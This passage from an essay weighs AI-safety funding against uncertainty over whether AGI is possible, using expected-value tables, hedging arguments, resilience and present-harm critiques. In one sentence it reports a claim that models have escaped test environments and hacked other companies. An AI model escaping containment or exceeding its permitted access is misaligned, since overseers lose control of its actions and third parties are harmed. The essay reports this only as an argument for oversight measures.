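A: 10(1 − p) + 3p − 1 = 9 − 7p

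B: 60(1 − p) − 20 = 40 − 60p

| p | Net value of A | Net value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.65 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 2/3 | 4.33 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 4.1 | −2 |

B breaks even at p = 2/3. A is worth its cost even to someone certain that AGI is impossible, because it still prevents an expected 3 units of harm for 1 unit of cost. That estimate depends on how likely it is that dangerous systems are possible without AGI. For example, there might be a 75 per cent chance that they are possible, in which case A prevents 4 units of harm, and otherwise it prevents none.

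If p is between 1 and 10 per cent, B's net value is between 34 and 39.4, so the choice of p within that range doesn't change the decision. A mistake about how well B works could easily change it. If B prevented only 20 units of harm instead of 60, its net value at p = 0.05 would be -1. The planner would do better to investigate how well B works than to refine p.

At p = 0.05, A prevents 9.65 units of harm per unit spent and B only 2.85, so B's higher net value isn't enough reason to buy it first. With 21 units to spend, the planner should buy both, provided they don't prevent the same harm. With only 20, B is the better choice, because a country gains little from a second register of the same incidents, so buying A twenty times wouldn't help twenty times as much.

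### When to hedge

A planner who assumes that AGI is possible can hedge by funding work like A, which also helps if AGI is impossible. One who assumes that AGI is impossible can hedge by keeping a small group of researchers who understand the risks, since training such people takes years. A hedge makes most sense when it requires giving up little or when it would be hard to change course later. At p = 0.05, funding A *instead of* B would be a poor hedge, because it would avoid a possible loss of 20 units but give up about 28 units of expected value.

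The planner's priorities also matter. A planner has a reason to spend more on research that helps only if AGI is possible if they most want to avoid catastrophe, and less if they most want to avoid wasting money. Such research is like fire insurance, which people don't regret buying just because their house didn't burn down, since the money is wasted only if a great danger turns out not to exist.

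In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, proposed a broader policy called worldview diversification. Under this policy, a foundation that finds several views plausible about what matters most puts substantial money behind each, even if one seems to offer the highest expected value. Karnofsky argued that returns diminish within each area, and that a foundation working in several areas keeps the staff and knowledge it would need if it changed its mind.

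One difficulty with worldview diversification is deciding how much money each view should get. If every view gets an equal share, someone can increase a view's funding by splitting it into two. The grants can also undo each other, as when a foundation pays one group to speed up AI and another to halt it. The approach is most useful for conflicts of values, such as how much a chicken's suffering counts compared with a person's. Whether AGI is possible is a question of fact, and a planner can measure the harm in lives either way, so weighting that harm by p, the probability that AGI is possible, already accounts for most of the disagreement.

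The philosopher Hilary Greaves and colleagues raise a deeper objection to hedging, arguing that wanting to be sure of making a difference oneself can conflict with wanting the world to go well. Suppose a thousand funders can each save one life for certain or take a 1 per cent chance of saving 200. Each may prefer the certain option, which would save 1,000 people in total. If they all took independent gambles instead, they would save 2,000 people on average, and would save more than 1,000 over 90 per cent of the time. Work on AGI doesn't fit this example completely, because the gambles aren't independent and would all fail if AGI is impossible.

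The economist Brigitte Roth Tran describes a financial alternative called mission hedging, in which a foundation holds shares in companies whose success would make its cause more urgent. A safety foundation with shares in AI developers would probably have more to spend if AI advanced quickly and less if it stalled. But AI companies could also prosper without AGI, and the shares would give the foundation a stake in firms it may need to criticise. Anthropic's conditions for an evaluator's independence include holding no equity in the company.

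### Why a small funder may specialise

Diminishing returns favour a mixture of work across the whole field. Suppose the field has $1 billion. Spending x million dollars on AGI-only work produces 10√x units of benefit if AGI is possible and none if it isn't, and spending y million on work that helps in every case produces 6√y. The best split is where another dollar does equally well in either place:

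x / y = (10(1 − p) / 6)²

If AGI is certain to be possible (p = 0), AGI-only work should get about $735 million. It should get $715 million at p = 0.05 and only $200 million at p = 0.7. Because a mixture of work is right even at p = 0, the case for it comes mainly from diminishing returns rather than from doubts about AGI.

A small foundation faces a different choice, because other funders have already spent most of the money. If the field is spending $900 million on AGI-only work and $100 million on the rest, another million produces about 0.16 units in the first area and 0.3 in the second. A foundation with $20 million a year should put all of it into the second area, because even the last million would do more good there. Spreading its money in the ideal proportions would do less to correct the imbalance. It also needs fewer specialists if it works in one area, though it should check occasionally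 whether larger funders have moved in.

### Societal resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue for a kind of work that hardly depends on whether AGI is possible. They want a broad range of defences, of which alignment is only one, and call societal resilience the most neglected. Resilience is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever the cause. For example, a hospital that can keep treating patients when its software fails contributes to this resilience.

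In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast AI transforms society. They still take the technology seriously, and count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so aligning a few companies' models wouldn't be enough.

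Making power grids and water systems more resilient is an obvious place to start, because the work keeps some of its value even if AGI is impossible. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than people are learning to guard against the risks. An operator who can run a water plant by hand is useful if an AGI attacks the plant, a narrow system makes a mistake or a storm cuts the power.

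However, resilience can't replace the rest of the portfolio. It works best against harm that society can survive and learn from, which excludes extinction. It also takes time to build, so if Kapoor and colleagues are wrong about the pace of change, a machine could become dangerous before institutions have adapted.

Their claim that resilience is neglected may also be going out of date. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to it, many times what philanthropists will spend on AI safety this year. But the money is only committed so far, and some of it could go to projects that are called resilience but do little to protect anyone. A funder should look for specific gaps, such as hospitals without a working backup, before deciding whether resilience needs more or less money.

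### The objection from present harms

Many critics think that focusing on AGI diverts attention from people whom AI already harms. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the vision of autonomous machines outperforming people is unproductive and dangerous, because it tends to concentrate power in an engineering elite and neglects technology that helps people work together. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that AGI is a poor goal because researchers don't agree on what intelligence or generality means. *AI Risks* (2023) warns that lawmakers who don't recognise the motives of the rival camps may miss AI's real consequences.

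These critics' argument doesn't depend on AGI being impossible. A minister who spends an afternoon on superintelligence has less time for a benefits agency whose software wrongly cuts off payments. The people who lose those payments are suffering now, and we can know this without estimating any probabilities.

Defenders of AGI-directed work can reply that much of it also deals with present harms. Jacobs defends the SAFE AI Act by pointing to models that have already escaped test environments and hacked other companies. Incident reports and outside evaluators would be useful against such systems even if nobody ever built an AGI. Cancelling an AGI safety grant also wouldn't necessarily free the money for victims of bad software, because a donor who worries about extinction might give it to preventing nuclear war instead.

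The reply is much weaker for research that applies only to superintelligence, which does nothing for people whom AI harms today. It is also incomplete for evaluation, because checking the most advanced models for deception won't help someone whose loan application was refused by a crude scoring program. A planner therefore has to compare particular projects. At p = 0.05, impossibility is a weak reason to prefer a project that addresses present-day harms, but that project may still be better if it is more likely to work.

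### Four mistakes and how to spot them

When planners treat "not soon" as "never", the mistake is usually visible in the evidence they cite. A memo might cite a forecast for 2043, or a survey about scaling up current methods, and then recommend ending all work on AGI, though neither source supports that.

People may also accept or reject a proof because of what they stand to gain. Someone who wants money for another programme may welcome a proof that AGI is impossible, and a safety organisation whose income depends on fear of AGI may dismiss the same proof without reading it. Planners can look for this bias by comparing how carefully each side's proofs were checked. A planner who asked three experts to find errors in one side's theorem but had nobody check the other's should send the other theorem to the same experts.

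Hedging twice means allowing for the same doubt at two stages. In the example of the $1 billion field, the best sum for AGI-only work at p = 0.05 is $715 million, which already allows for the chance that AGI is impossible. If the planner then moves a fifth of that elsewhere "in case AGI is impossible", the remaining $572 million would be right for someone who put p at about 31 per cent. The mistake is easy to find if planners have to record a reason for each cut in the budget document, because the same reason will appear twice.

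Some people also refuse to say what would change their minds. A sceptic may dismiss each new achievement as "not real intelligence", while an enthusiast may call each failure temporary. Both can avoid this by writing down a prediction before seeing the result, along with how much p should change if it fails.

### What should change the probability, and when to review it

| Observation | Effect on p |
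|---|---|
| Independent experts accept a proof that no machine can do some intellectual task that people do, and the same proof doesn't rule out brains or existing machines | A large rise |
| Scientists find that thinking depends on a physical process no computer can simulate | A moderate rise, because people might build a device that uses the same process |
| Machines make no progress on an important ability for decades, despite new methods and far more computing power | A small rise |
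| A machine does what a critic had said in advance no machine could do | A fall in the probability of that critic's argument |
| A computer model of an animal's whole nervous system behaves like the animal in new situations | A fall, mainly for Landgrebe and Smith's argument |
| Expert reviewers accept open-ended research that AI agents carried out alone | A small fall |
| A company misses a release date or announces that it has built AGI | None by itself |

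Kapoor and colleagues are already testing whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. The researchers plan to repeat the tests with better models, so it will be easy to track whether the results change. The rejections are some evidence that agents perform worse on tasks a computer can't check than on tasks it can, but they are only weak evidence that AGI is impossible, because nobody had much reason to expect the first agents to succeed.

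The planner can also work out in advance how much evidence it would take to reverse a decision. Measure B stops being worthwhile at p = 2/3, or odds of 2:1. Starting from p = 0.05, or odds of 1:19, the planner would need evidence that is 38 times as likely if AGI is impossible as if it is possible. A proof that survived expert scrutiny could be strong enough, but a new book that repeats an old argument won't be.

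Reviewing p once a year is probably enough, with an extra review whenever one of the observations in the table occurs. Reviewing a new proof may take longer, since critics can take months to find an error. The choice of measures should be reviewed more often. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If the companies comply, a foundation may do more good by funding something other than audits, even if its estimate of p hasn't changed.
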